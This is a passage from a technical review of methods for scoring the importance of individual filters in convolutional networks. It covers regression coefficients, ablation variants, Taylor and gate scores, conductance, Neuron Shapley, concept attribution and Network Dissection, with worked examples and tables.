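where β̂_k is the estimated coefficient, X is the table of averages, and s² is the sum of squared errors divided by the number of images minus the number of coefficients. With more filters than images, XᵀX has no inverse and the divisor in s² is negative, so this t-value doesn't exist. Three of the formulas that Yang and colleagues print also differ from the standard regression statistics, so readers can't interpret the resulting values in the usual way.

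In smaller layers, XᵀX may be invertible, but the ridge penalty still biases the coefficients. Suppose two filters each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, their true coefficients are 1 and 0, and λ is 0.1. As the number of images grows, the ridge estimates converge to 0.725 and 0.225 instead of the true values. The penalty assigns part of the first filter's effect to the second, which has no effect of its own.

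The t-value of the second filter, which is its coefficient divided by its standard error, becomes more misleading with more data. The standard error shrinks as the number of images grows, while the coefficient stays near 0.225. If the output also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the t-value is about 1.8 for 100 images and 5.8 for 1,000. Researchers usually call a t-value above 2 significant.

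Augmentation inflates the t-values further. The 2,065 images include about eight per scan, but the standard error formula treats them as independent. If the copies were identical, the t-values would be too large by a factor of about √8, or 2.8. Altered copies carry some new information, so the true factor is probably smaller.

Statisticians have adapted ridge regression for this purpose. Bühlmann estimates the projection bias using the lasso, another kind of regression, then subtracts it and widens the uncertainty to cover any remaining bias. He also corrects for testing many coefficients at once, which matters here because 2,048 filters with no effect would produce about 100 false findings at the usual 5% level. *Ridge Regression Revisited* (2020) corrects for bias, sets small coefficients to zero (thresholding), and uses repeated resampling to measure uncertainty. *Optimal Bias-Correction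 and Valid Inference in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* (2024) derives the distribution of its corrected estimates so that researchers can test them. These methods assume that the output is a linear function of the predictors plus random error, which is generally not true of a network's output.

Another problem is that Yang and colleagues augmented the images before splitting them into training and test sets. With eight versions of each scan and a random fifth of the images held out, the chance that the other seven versions of a test image are all held out too is about 1 in 78,000. Nearly every test image would have another version of the same scan in the training set, so test accuracy would be a poor measure of how well the network does on new patients. Splitting the scans first and augmenting only the training scans avoids this.

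### Filter 20 in different layers

The order of filters within a layer is arbitrary, so filter 20 in one convolutional layer doesn't correspond to filter 20 in the next. A filter number whose coefficient stays positive across the AlexNet's layers therefore doesn't identify a component of the network.

Chance alone can produce such patterns. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, with 96 filters in the first. If the coefficient for each of 96 filter numbers had a random sign in each layer, about three numbers would be positive in all five layers and about three would be negative in all five. The nine layers in which filter 20 has a positive coefficient are also not all independent, because normalisation and pooling layers keep the filter numbering of the convolutional layer before them.

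Correlations between layers have the same problem. Suppose three filters in one layer have the coefficients 3, 1 and −2, and three in the next have 2, 1 and −3. The correlation between the two lists is 0.98. But an equivalent network could have the second layer's filters in reverse order, which would make the second list −3, 1, 2 and the correlation −0.90. So the negative correlation between stage 4 and the earlier stages doesn't show that stage 4 does any harm. The stages of a ResNet-50 also have different numbers of feature maps, from 256 to 2,048, so computing a correlation between two stages requires choosing which entries to leave out.

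Some of the reported correlations compare matching filters, because batch normalisation and residual connections preserve the filter numbering. The strong correlation between a convolution and its normalisation is therefore real, but expected. Within a ResNet stage, each block adds to the running total in channel 263. This could explain why filter 263 stays positive through most of stage 4, and why the correlations fall as later blocks add more to the total.

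### Checking the scores

Yang and colleagues check their scores by looking at feature maps. When a layer's prediction was good, its top positive filters highlighted part of the tumour. In the AlexNet's second convolutional layer, these were filters 20, 26, 62, 45 and 31. When the prediction was poor, some negative filters highlighted the tumour and some positive filters missed it. Yang and colleagues count both results as support, reasoning that a layer with a wrong understanding of the image should predict badly. By that reasoning, only images with good predictions could count against the scores.

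Ablation would be a more direct test. If filters 28 and 35 lower the AlexNet's accuracy, deleting them should raise it, and by more than deleting filters picked at random. Yang and colleagues don't report removing any filter. Without such a test, the sign of a coefficient is hard to interpret, partly because a regression can give a filter a negative coefficient merely because that cancels noise in another filter.

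The choice of output for the regression to predict also matters. Yang and colleagues describe the coefficients as relating filters to the predictions "in each layer", which suggests that they used the predictions from the first step. For an early layer, that prediction comes from a shortened network, and the full network never computes it. Filters that matter to the shortened network may not matter much to the full one, which can combine early filters in ways that the shortened network leaves out.

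Probabilities are also awkward to model with a linear formula. In a two-class network, adding 2 to the difference between the class scores raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.99. A filter with the same effect on the scores for every image would therefore seem to matter for uncertain images and hardly at all for the rest. Regressing the difference between the class scores avoids this problem.

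This change also lets us check the regression on the last layer of a ResNet, where the true coefficients are known. They are the final layer's tumour weights minus its no-tumour weights. If the regression can't recover them, there is little reason to trust it on earlier layers, where the true coefficients are unknown. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) similarly uses the final layer's own weights as a standard for judging explanations, which requires no fitting.

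### Regressions with better tests

One way to make regression coefficients trustworthy is to have the network use them to compute its output. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) replaced a network's final layer with a new regression on the same features. The regression used the elastic net, which combines the ridge penalty with a penalty on the coefficients' absolute sizes. The second penalty sets most coefficients to zero. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%, although each class used at most a few dozen features instead of 2,048.

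They then tested whether the largest coefficients account for the network's behaviour, by keeping only the ten largest for each class or only the rest:

| Final layer | All features | Top 10 only | All except the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

In the original layer, the network does almost as well without the top ten features as with them alone, so those features explain only part of how it decides. In the sparse layer, the top ten features account for nearly all of the accuracy. This makes the explanation much more faithful, but it describes a modified network and covers only the last layer.

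A second approach leaves the network unchanged and uses stricter statistics. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) introduces a procedure called CUTTIE and applies it to a convolutional network that reads DNA sequences. CUTTIE uses one set of data to train the network, a second to group correlated units into a tree of clusters, and a third to test whether a cluster carries information about the target that the rest of the layer doesn't. Each test predicts both the target and the cluster's activations from the remaining units, then checks whether the two sets of errors correlate.

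Testing starts with the whole layer and moves to smaller clusters only within clusters that pass. In a layer of 64 units, the whole layer has to pass at the 5% level, a cluster of eight at 0.6% and a single unit at 0.08%. This keeps the chance of even one false finding in the layer below 5%, provided that the predictions used in each test are accurate enough. Testing clusters also helps with duplicate filters. Two identical filters would each fail a separate test because neither adds anything to the other, but they can pass as a pair.

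CUTTIE's target is the measured outcome, not the network's output, so with activations as the scores it can pick out units whose information the network does not use. A second version replaces activations with relevance scores, which trace a prediction back through the network, to find the units that the network uses. Neither version changes a unit to measure the effect.

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) used that intervention to generate the data for the regression. They set a random 5% of the 22,720 filters in an ImageNet ResNet-50 to zero and recorded the correct class's score minus the highest other score on a given image. After 100,000 such runs, or more than four for every filter, they regressed this margin on binary variables marking which filters each run had deleted. They call the method COAR. Because the deletions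 are random, even two filters with identical activations are rarely deleted together, so the regression can separate their effects.

Shah and colleagues tested the coefficients on random deletions not used to fit the regression. The predicted and actual results correlated at 0.65 on average. The best alternative they tried, scoring each filter by deleting it alone, reached 0.34. Since 0.65² is about 0.42, adding up separate filter effects leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

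The coefficients apply to one image at a time, but Shah and colleagues also tested a global score, made by averaging them over a class. They compared each filter's scores on pictures of chain-link fences with those on other pictures, and set the eight filters that stood out most to zero. Accuracy on chain-link fences fell from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy held steady. Their code is public, so others can run the same test on the brain-scan networks. They caution that setting a filter to zero isn't the same as removing it, because the later layers then receive activations unlike any that occurred in training.

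## Measuring a filter's importance by removing it

Shah and colleagues could check their regression by deleting filters and measuring the effect. Many researchers skip the regression and define a filter's importance as how much removing it changes the network's output.

Defining a filter's importance by the effect of removing it works in cases where correlation fails. For example, an unused copy of an edge filter gets an importance of zero. The arbitrary scale of a filter's activations doesn't distort the measure either. Anyone who wants to shrink or repair a network also needs to know what a change will do, which correlations alone can't predict.

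The main objection follows from Shah and colleagues' caution about zeros: some of the resulting errors may come from the odd values that later layers receive and not from the loss of the filter. How serious this is depends on the details of the intervention. Write f(x) for the network's output on image x, and f(x; k = r) for its output when r replaces the feature map of filter k and everything else stays fixed. The importance of filter k is then

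I_k = average of L( f(x; k = r), y ) − average of L( f(x), y )

where y is the correct label, L is a loss (a number that grows as the output gets worse), and the averages run over a set of images. Anyone using the formula has to choose the replacement r, the loss L and the images.

A filter's measured importance also depends on the choice of y. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) compare the altered network's predictions with the original network's predictions instead of the labels. If a filter causes mistakes, removing it lowers the loss against the labels, which makes its importance negative, but raises the loss against the original predictions, which makes its importance positive.

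### What to put in the filter's place

The simplest replacement is zero. This is harmless for a filter that is usually inactive, but a filter whose map always lies between 4 and 6 never produces a zero in normal use. With batch normalisation, the result also depends on whether we set the map to zero before or after the normalisation. For the edge filter in the first worked example, a zero set before the normalisation comes out as 0.5.

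Mean ablation replaces a filter's activation with its average over the dataset, which keeps the typical size of the signal. Resample ablation replaces it with the filter's activation on another image drawn at random, so every replacement is a value that really occurs. Three example filters illustrate how much the choice of replacement matters, with importance measured as the average squared change in an output. For filters A and B, the output equals the activation, and for filter C, it equals the activation up to a cap of 1.

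| Filter | Activations | Zero | Mean | Resample | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5 and 6, equally often | 25.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| B | 0, 0 and 3, equally often | 3.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| C | 0 on 90% of images, 10 on the rest | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Zero ablation ranks A far above B and C, mean ablation ranks them B, C, A, and resampling ranks them B, A, C. Zero ablation gives A a huge score because it removes a large constant that carries no information about the image. Mean ablation overrates C because C's average activation is 1, which is enough to push the output to its cap, so the network responds to every image as if it contained C's pattern.

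Li and Janson give names to the two effects that these numbers mix. Deletion is the loss of what the filter's value would have conveyed about the image. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the network respond as it would to a different image, or in a way it never responded to any training image. They argue that importance should cover deletion only. Their optimal ablation therefore replaces the component with whichever constant does least damage:

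a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L( f(x; k = a), f(x) )

No replacement that ignores the image can do less damage than the best constant, a*. If the replacement is drawn at random without regard to the image, its expected loss is an average of the losses for different constants, and that average can't be lower than the loss for a*. Any extra loss under zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing, since a* removes just as much information. In the table, a* equals the mean for A and B because the output is linear in the activation. For C, a* is 0.1, which differs from the mean.

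There is no formula for a* in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They tested the method on GPT-2-small, a language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. If their interpretation is right, most of the damage the older methods measured on this task came from spoofing.

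Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a nearly identical input that lacks only the relevant information. They made these inputs by swapping the names for other names. The rank correlations were 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. They argue that optimal ablation, their own method, can be more accurate than counterfactual ablation, so the 0.907 is evidence of agreement more than of accuracy. For photographs, a counterfactual might be the same zebra with its stripes painted out, which is much harder to make than a sentence with a new name.

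The proof doesn't depend on the type of network, but the percentages do, and a convolutional network may have more or less spoofing. In a convolutional network, the constant can be a single number for the whole feature map or a different number at each position. Separate numbers preserve regularities such as a bright sky at the top of most photographs. In either case, optimal ablation gives a lower bound on the damage from replacing the filter's output with a constant while the network's weights stay fixed. A network trained without the filter might perform better than the ablated one.

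### Counting the accuracy lost

The most direct score is the drop in accuracy. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, call it classification accuracy reduction, or CAR. For filter i in layer L,

CAR(i, L) = accuracy of the full network − accuracy without filter i

CAR also has a version for a single class c, CARᶜ(i, L), which is the same difference calculated only on images of that class. Both can be negative, because a network sometimes classifies better without one of its filters.

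They used CAR to shrink AlexNet, repeatedly removing the filter with the lowest score. In the second layer, they could remove 102 of the 256 filters before accuracy fell from 57% to 54%. They had sorted the layer's filters by eye into 30 groups, each containing filters that respond to similar patterns, and the procedure tended to keep at least one filter from each group.

Of the first 20 filters removed from each layer, 17 in the first layer and 14 in the second responded to colour. Abbasi-Asl and Yu conclude that shape matters more than colour for recognising objects. The counts are hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of colour filters in each layer. If half the filters in a layer respond to colour, about ten of 20 chosen at random would do so.

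They use the per-class version to describe filters in words. Removing one filter in the fifth layer reduced accuracy most for classes including steep arch bridges and soup bowls, and least for classes including mailbags and altars. The image patches that activated this filter most strongly showed smooth elliptical curves. Two other filters gave similarly sensible results, one for the heads of birds and insects and one for long objects such as oboes.

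Lists of extreme classes are prone to noise, however. Suppose removing a filter turned 2% of answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, at random. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so one or two of its 1,000 classes would still lose a net five images, or ten percentage points of accuracy, and would top the list. The match with the image patches suggests these three lists are more than noise, but Abbasi-Asl and Yu picked the three filters from among the most important in the layer, where real effects are easiest to find.

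Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when the network's answer for an image changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A filter could raise the correct class's score on every photograph and still have a CAR of zero if the network would have been right without it, but by a smaller margin. The loss is more sensitive, and most of the scores that take less computation are based on it.

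### Estimating the effect without removing anything

Removing filters one at a time is slow. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) did it in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* for a VGG16 retrained to recognise 200 species of birds. The network has 4,224 filters, and testing each removal on nearly 6,000 images took about 25 million image evaluations. Filters in deeper layers were typically less important, but every layer had some of the network's most important filters and some of its least important.

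They then deleted filters in order of these measurements. Accuracy held up better when they started with the filters whose removal changed the loss least in either direction than when they started with those whose removal lowered the loss. A negative score is therefore not a reliable sign that the network can do without a filter, at least once other filters are also gone.

The cheapest substitute for these measurements uses no images at all. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, score a filter by adding up the absolute values of its weights:

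s_j = Σ |w|

"Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets" argues that filters with small weights tend to produce weak activations, so removing them should affect the network least. In a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, removing these filters cut computation by 34%, and the error rate after retraining was 6.60%, compared with 6.75% before the filters were removed. But retraining lets the remaining filters compensate for the removed ones, so this result doesn't show that the removed filters did little.

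Computing a filter's weight norm involves no intervention, and in many networks the size of the weights is arbitrary. Batch normalisation divides each map by its standard deviation, so multiplying all of a filter's weights by ten makes its norm ten times larger without changing the normalised map. The norm can still be informative, because training tends to produce some sizes and not others, but this has to be measured for each network.

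A better estimate comes from the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss C changes as some value in the network changes. Training calculates gradients anyway. If h is a filter's activation and ∂C/∂h is the gradient, a straight-line approximation (the first-order Taylor expansion) gives the loss with the activation set to zero:

C(h = 0) ≈ C(h) − h · ∂C/∂h

so the size of the change is about |h · ∂C/∂h|. For example, suppose the loss is (h − 3)² and h is 2. The loss is 1 and the gradient is −2, so the estimated change is 4. The true loss at h = 0 is 9, a change of 8. The estimate has the right direction but misses the curvature.

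For a whole feature map with values z_m at M positions, Molchanov and colleagues' 2016 score is

Θ = | (1/M) Σ_m z_m · ∂C/∂z_m |

averaged over images. One forward pass and one backward pass per image give the score for every filter in the network at once. The same approach works for other replacements. To estimate mean ablation, for instance, we multiply the gradient by the distance from h to the mean instead of the distance from h to zero.

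Because the Taylor score takes the absolute value of each product before averaging, it measures how much removing a filter would change the loss on individual images, in either direction. In a signed average, products with opposite signs would cancel over the dataset, since the average gradient is close to zero by the end of training. A filter with products of +3 on one image and −3 on another has a signed average of 0 and an absolute average of 3. A filter that helps on half the images and hurts equally on the other half would rank high, even if removing it didn't change the network's overall accuracy.

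In Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, the score became simpler to compute. Imagine multiplying each feature map by a number g that always equals 1, called a gate. Setting g to 0 would remove the map, so the gradient with respect to g estimates the effect of removal. If the gate comes straight after batch normalisation, the chain rule gives

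score = ( γ · ∂C/∂γ + β · ∂C/∂β )²

where γ and β are the normalisation's two learned numbers for that map. Everything in this formula is already available during training.

When individual filters in ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, were set to zero, the measured changes in loss had a rank correlation over all layers of 0.965 with the gate score and 0.587 with weight magnitude. Within single layers, the correlations averaged 0.870 and 0.651, respectively. The gate score agrees impressively well with zero ablation, so it also shares that method's faults.

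The correlation depends strongly on the gate's position. In a smaller ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation for the first convolution in each block was 0.955 with the gate after batch normalisation and 0.275 with the gate before it. The lower value is probably due to normalisation during training, which cancels any change in a map's overall scale. When the gate comes first, making g slightly smaller therefore has no effect on the output, and the gradient with respect to g is close to zero for every filter. Setting g to exactly 0 does change the output, because no rescaling can recover an empty map, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of removing a filter.

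### Adding up gradients from a blank image

A gradient can mislead in a similar way when a filter's effect has reached its maximum. Once a striped pattern has raised the zebra score as far as it can, adding slightly more of it makes no difference, so the gradient is zero, even though deleting the pattern might change the prediction. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) address this by summing gradients over a series of images that changes gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the photograph.

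Let x be the photograph, x′ the baseline and α the fraction of the way from one to the other. For a hidden unit with activation y, they define its conductance as

Cond(y) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂x_i) dα

where F is the network's output, the sum runs over pixels and the integral runs from α = 0 to α = 1. For a filter, they add up the conductances of all the positions in its map. The conductances in any one layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline. They call this property completeness, and the Taylor score doesn't have it.

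Two cases adapted from their paper show the difference. In both, the layer has only one unit, and its activation is zero for the black image.

| Output as a function of activation a | a for the photograph | Activation × gradient | Effect of setting a to 0 | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, up to a cap of 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a − 1 if a is above 1, otherwise 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Conductance differs from zero ablation when a filter is already active on the black image. If the filter's map stays constant along the path from the black image to the input, its conductance is zero, however much the next layer depends on it. The baseline has the same role as the replacement value in ablation, and a white or blurred baseline could give different scores.

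The formula looks expensive because it needs the gradient of every unit with respect to every pixel. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) contains a proof that total conductance equals a simpler integral along the path of the unit's own activation. The chain rule shows why. As α increases, the pixel terms together add up to the rate at which y changes, so

Cond(y) = ∫ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

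We can take about 50 steps from the black image to the photograph, multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activation since the last step, and add up the products. We need only one backward pass per step to do this for every unit in the network.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception network trained on ImageNet. For each of 100 images, they deleted the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and recorded the drop in the top class's score. The correlation with the measured drops was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.49 for an integral of the gradients alone, and 0.07 for plain activation. They regard the high figure for activation times gradient as an artefact, since deleting a single filter closely resembles taking a gradient. But if importance means the effect of removing one filter, that resemblance is an advantage. The near-zero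 figure for plain activation is more useful because it confirms that a strong response is poor evidence of importance.

Conductance looked better when several filters were removed together. On average, deleting the 3.7 filters with the highest conductance, out of 5,484 in the network, was enough to change the prediction for an image. Only three images needed more than ten deletions. Deleting the ten filters with the highest integrals of gradients alone changed the prediction for only five of the 100 images.

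Conductance also did best at choosing filters for a whole class. The researchers averaged each score over images of a class, then trained small classifiers on the chosen filters to distinguish five classes. With five filters, accuracy averaged 69% for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient. With 20 filters, the averages were 88% and 84%. This experiment measures whether the chosen filters carry information about the class, but a filter can carry information that the network never uses.

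### Averaging over every order of removal

All of these scores measure the importance of filters one at a time, starting from the complete network, but filters interact. Suppose a network classifies 50% of images correctly with neither of two filters, A and B, 50% with only A, 60% with only B and 90% with both. Removing A from the complete network lowers accuracy by 30 points, and removing B lowers it by 40. These drops add up to 70 points, but removing both filters lowers accuracy by only 40.

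The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team game, avoids this double counting. We add the filters in every possible order and average what each one contributes when it arrives. If A comes first it adds nothing, and if it comes second it adds 30, so its value is 15. B adds 40 or 10, so its value is 25. The values now add up to 40. For a set N of n filters and a performance measure V, the value of filter i is

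φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [ V(S with i) − V(S) ] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where S runs over every set of filters that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the set, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, argue for this formula from the properties that a fair division of credit should have. A filter that never changes performance should get zero. Two filters that are interchangeable in every set should get equal values. If performance is the sum of two measures, such as accuracy on two sets of images, each filter's value should be the sum of its two values. No other way of dividing up the full network's performance satisfies all of these.

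Their network was Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters and hence 2^17,216 sets. They estimate the values by sampling, as follows.

1. Put all the filters in a random order.
2. Start with the complete network and remove filters in that order, replacing each one's output with its mean.
3. After each removal, measure accuracy on 128 random images and credit the drop to the filter just removed.
4. When accuracy falls below a set threshold, stop and count the remaining filters' contributions as zero.
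5. Repeat with new orders, averaging each filter's contributions.

The fourth step saves most of the computation, because removing about a tenth of the filters at random is enough to ruin Inception-v3. In principle a filter's value covers every possible set of filters, but nearly all of those sets make a useless network, so in practice the value describes the filter's effect in networks that keep at least about 90% of their filters.

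Ghorbani and Zou save more work by treating the problem as a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler has to find the best of many slot machines without wasting money on poor ones. They keep a confidence interval for every filter's value and stop sampling a filter once its whole interval lies above or below the 100th-largest estimate. They continue until no undecided filters are left. In a test on SqueezeNet, a small network with 2,976 filters, this took 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling needed, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988.

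The procedure is designed to find the top filters, and its estimates for the rest are much less informative. The values in Inception-v3 add up to roughly its accuracy of 0.74, so the average filter has a value of about 0.00004. This is smaller than the tolerance of 0.0001 that Ghorbani and Zou set for their estimates.

Replacing the ten highest-valued filters with their means reduced accuracy on separate test images from 74% to 38%. Replacing 20 reduced it to 8%, and replacing 30, less than 0.2% of the network, made it no better than guessing. Replacing 20 random filters made no difference. Many of the top 100 filters are in early layers and respond to simple properties such as brightness, vertical stripes or smoothness.

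Every later layer depends on the early ones, so a fault in an early layer spreads through the whole network. The collapse therefore doesn't show that these 30 filters do nearly all of the network's computation. Some of the collapse may also be spoofing, since mean ablation did about three times as much damage as the best constant in Li and Janson's language model. Ghorbani and Zou kept all the other weights fixed because retraining for every set of removed filters would have taken far too much computation. Retraining briefly after removing the 30 filters would show how much of the damage is permanent.

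Ghorbani and Zou spread the calculation for Inception-v3 over 100 machines with 12 processor cores each, and it took 21 hours. Conductance took 19 hours on the same machines. To reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, they had to remove about twice as many filters when they ranked them by conductance. The scores in this section differ greatly in cost:

| Score | What it measures | Cost for n filters and m images |
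|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Size of the filter's weights | No images needed |
| Taylor estimate | Approximate change in loss with the map set to zero | m forward and backward passes |
| Conductance | Share of the output gained between baseline and photograph | About 50 × m forward and backward passes |
| Accuracy reduction | Accuracy lost without the filter | n × m forward passes |
| Optimal ablation | Least damage from any constant replacement | A separate optimisation for each filter |
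| Sampled Shapley value | Average contribution over orders of removal | An evaluation for each removal, over thousands of orders |

### Changing the images instead of the filters

Another approach is to change the images and observe how the filters respond. Wu, Su and colleagues (2020) do this in *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution*, using a method they call Attacking for Interpretability. They object that most global explanations only average the gradients of separate images, and that a gradient describes the network's behaviour only close to one image. They instead look for a single pattern that changes the network's prediction across a whole class.

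For images x_1 to x_N that the network assigns to class y, they search for the smallest pattern δ such that the network no longer assigns any x_i − δ to y. They call this pattern a feature occluder. It also has to work on copies of the images with slight noise and rotation, because otherwise the search might settle on a fragile trick. Once they have δ, the score of unit j is its average drop in activation,

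s_j = (1/N) Σ_i [ f_j(x_i) − f_j(x_i − δ) ]

with negative scores set to zero. A filter's score is the sum over its map, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Wu and colleagues learned occluders for 100 ImageNet classes. Subtracting them reduced ResNet-50's average accuracy from 87.7% to 9.7%, and the results for GoogLeNet and VGG16 were similar. To test the filter scores, they weighted each feature map by its score, added the maps together and trained a small network to recognise the class from the result. This network was right 95.9% of the time for ResNet-50, compared with 89.0% when they used averaged gradients as the weights and 50% for guessing.

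In a second stage, they measured how well the weighted sum of maps distinguishes images with a given concept, such as a banded texture, from other images. They cut photographs into segments, grouped similar segments into concepts and ranked the concepts for each class. In an intervention, adding the top five concepts to a blank image restored over 74% of the original accuracy, and deleting them from a photograph removed over 45% of it.

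This is good evidence that the highly ranked concepts matter to the network. The evidence for the individual filter scores is weaker, because nobody intervenes on a filter. An unused copy of an edge filter would lose as much activation as the original and get the same score. A filter whose activations happened to be twice as large would score twice as high. The occluder might also work by adding signs of another class, in which case some filters that lose activation would not have contributed to its effect. A natural further test would be to delete the top-scoring filters and measure the damage.

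### One filter, several rankings

Whichever method we choose, a filter's importance can differ between the whole dataset, one class and one image. Suppose a network sorts photographs into 1,000 equally common classes. Removing filter A lowers accuracy on every class by one percentage point, while removing filter B lowers accuracy on zebras by 60 points and doesn't affect the other classes. Removing B therefore reduces overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, compared with 1 point for A, but reduces accuracy on zebras 60 times as much as removing A does. For one photograph of a zebra in thick fog, where the stripes are barely visible, removing B may have no effect and removing A may change the network's answer.

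Some filters in Inception-v3 matter mainly to particular classes, and an overall ranking would hide most of them. Ghorbani and Zou recalculated the filters' Shapley values using accuracy on a single class as the measure of performance, leaving out the 20% of filters that mattered most overall. For carousels, removing the top ten remaining filters reduced accuracy on the class to 20%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. For each of the four classes they show, removing the top 40 badly damaged recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact. Class-specific filters are more common in deep layers, while filters that matter to all classes tend to be in early ones.

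The ranking of filters also depends on the measure used to value them. An adversarial attack adds a faint pattern to an image to make the network misclassify it. When Ghorbani and Zou replaced accuracy with the attack's success rate minus accuracy on clean images, the new values had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the old ones. Removing the 16 filters with the highest new values cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 67%. They note that an attacker who knew about the removal could design a new attack.

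A filter's measured importance also depends on the dataset. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet to recognise gender from photographs of celebrities, and it was 98% accurate on similar photographs. They then calculated each filter's value on a different collection, with equal numbers of black and white women and men. Some filters had negative values on these images, and removing the worst of them raised accuracy for black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. Removing them reduced accuracy on the celebrity photographs only slightly, so a ranking based on those photographs alone would have shown little of the harm these filters did.

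How well a quickly computed score works also varies with the data. Molchanov and colleagues' 2016 experiments included two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one retrained to recognise flowers. On ImageNet, the weight norm and the Taylor score were about equally good, with within-layer rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.58 with the measured effect of removing a filter. On flowers, the weight norm was nearly useless, with a correlation of 0.17, while the Taylor score's was 0.77.

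A filter may be important to a class in every photograph of a dataset because of what else those photographs contain. Ghorbani and Zou show two filters for the dumbbell class. One responds to dumbbell shapes. The other responds to people with bare arms, probably because so many pictures of dumbbells include someone lifting them. The second filter could well have no importance in pictures of dumbbells in a rack.

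## Giving filters meanings and tracing their connections

Filter numbers are arbitrary, so someone who learns that filter 212 has the highest score for a class knows little beyond which filter to delete to damage that class. Ghorbani and Zou's ranking for the dumbbell class, for example, doesn't show that one of the ranked filters responds to bare arms.

Two networks can have the same filter labels and importance rankings but combine the filters differently. Suppose each network has a filter for wheels and a filter for car windows, and deleting either filter lowers the network's accuracy on cars by 30 points. One network requires the windows to be above the wheels, and the other accepts any arrangement, so only the second would recognise an overturned car. To tell the networks apart, we have to look at how later filters combine the two feature maps.

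Describing how a network classifies requires the filters' meanings and connections as well as their importance scores. Some uses of a ranking need only the scores. For example, Ghorbani and Zou could remove the filters that harmed accuracy for black women without knowing what those filters detected.

### Labelling filters automatically

Looking at images filter by filter is slow and subjective. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the work in *Network Dissection*, using a collection of images with labels for the pixels that show each of more than a thousand concepts. The concepts are objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. For each filter, the procedure is:

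1. Threshold: record the filter's activations at all positions in all images, and find the value that only 0.5% of them exceed.
2. Mask: enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where the activation is above the threshold.
3. Overlap: for each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the mask and the concept's labelled area, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them. Both counts run over the whole collection.
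4. Label: give the filter the concept with the highest overlap, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

The overlap score is called intersection over union. Even a cut-off of 0.04 can be hard to reach, because the mask from the first step covers only about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a mask that falls entirely on the concept scores just 0.5/5 = 0.1. If a concept covers 20%, the score can be at most about 0.025, which is below the cut-off, so a perfect detector for that concept would get no label.

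The cut-off is lenient for small concepts. If the mask and the concept cover equal areas, just under 8% of the mask has to lie on the concept for a score of 0.04. A filter labelled "lamp" might therefore respond mostly to other things. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2018) raised the cut-off to 0.2 for object parts and calculated the overlap separately for each image.

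*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of their work, raises two further problems with Network Dissection. The method describes only the strongest 0.5% of a filter's activations, although the next layer also receives the rest. It also assumes that the collection has a label for each filter's pattern. A filter could respond consistently to the joint between two body parts and still match none of the labels.

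### Removing the units behind one scene class

A label gains weight if the labelled filters turn out to matter where we would expect them to. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*. They used a VGG16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy on that class fell when they removed the unit alone. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on new photographs. For ski resorts, the results were:

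| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

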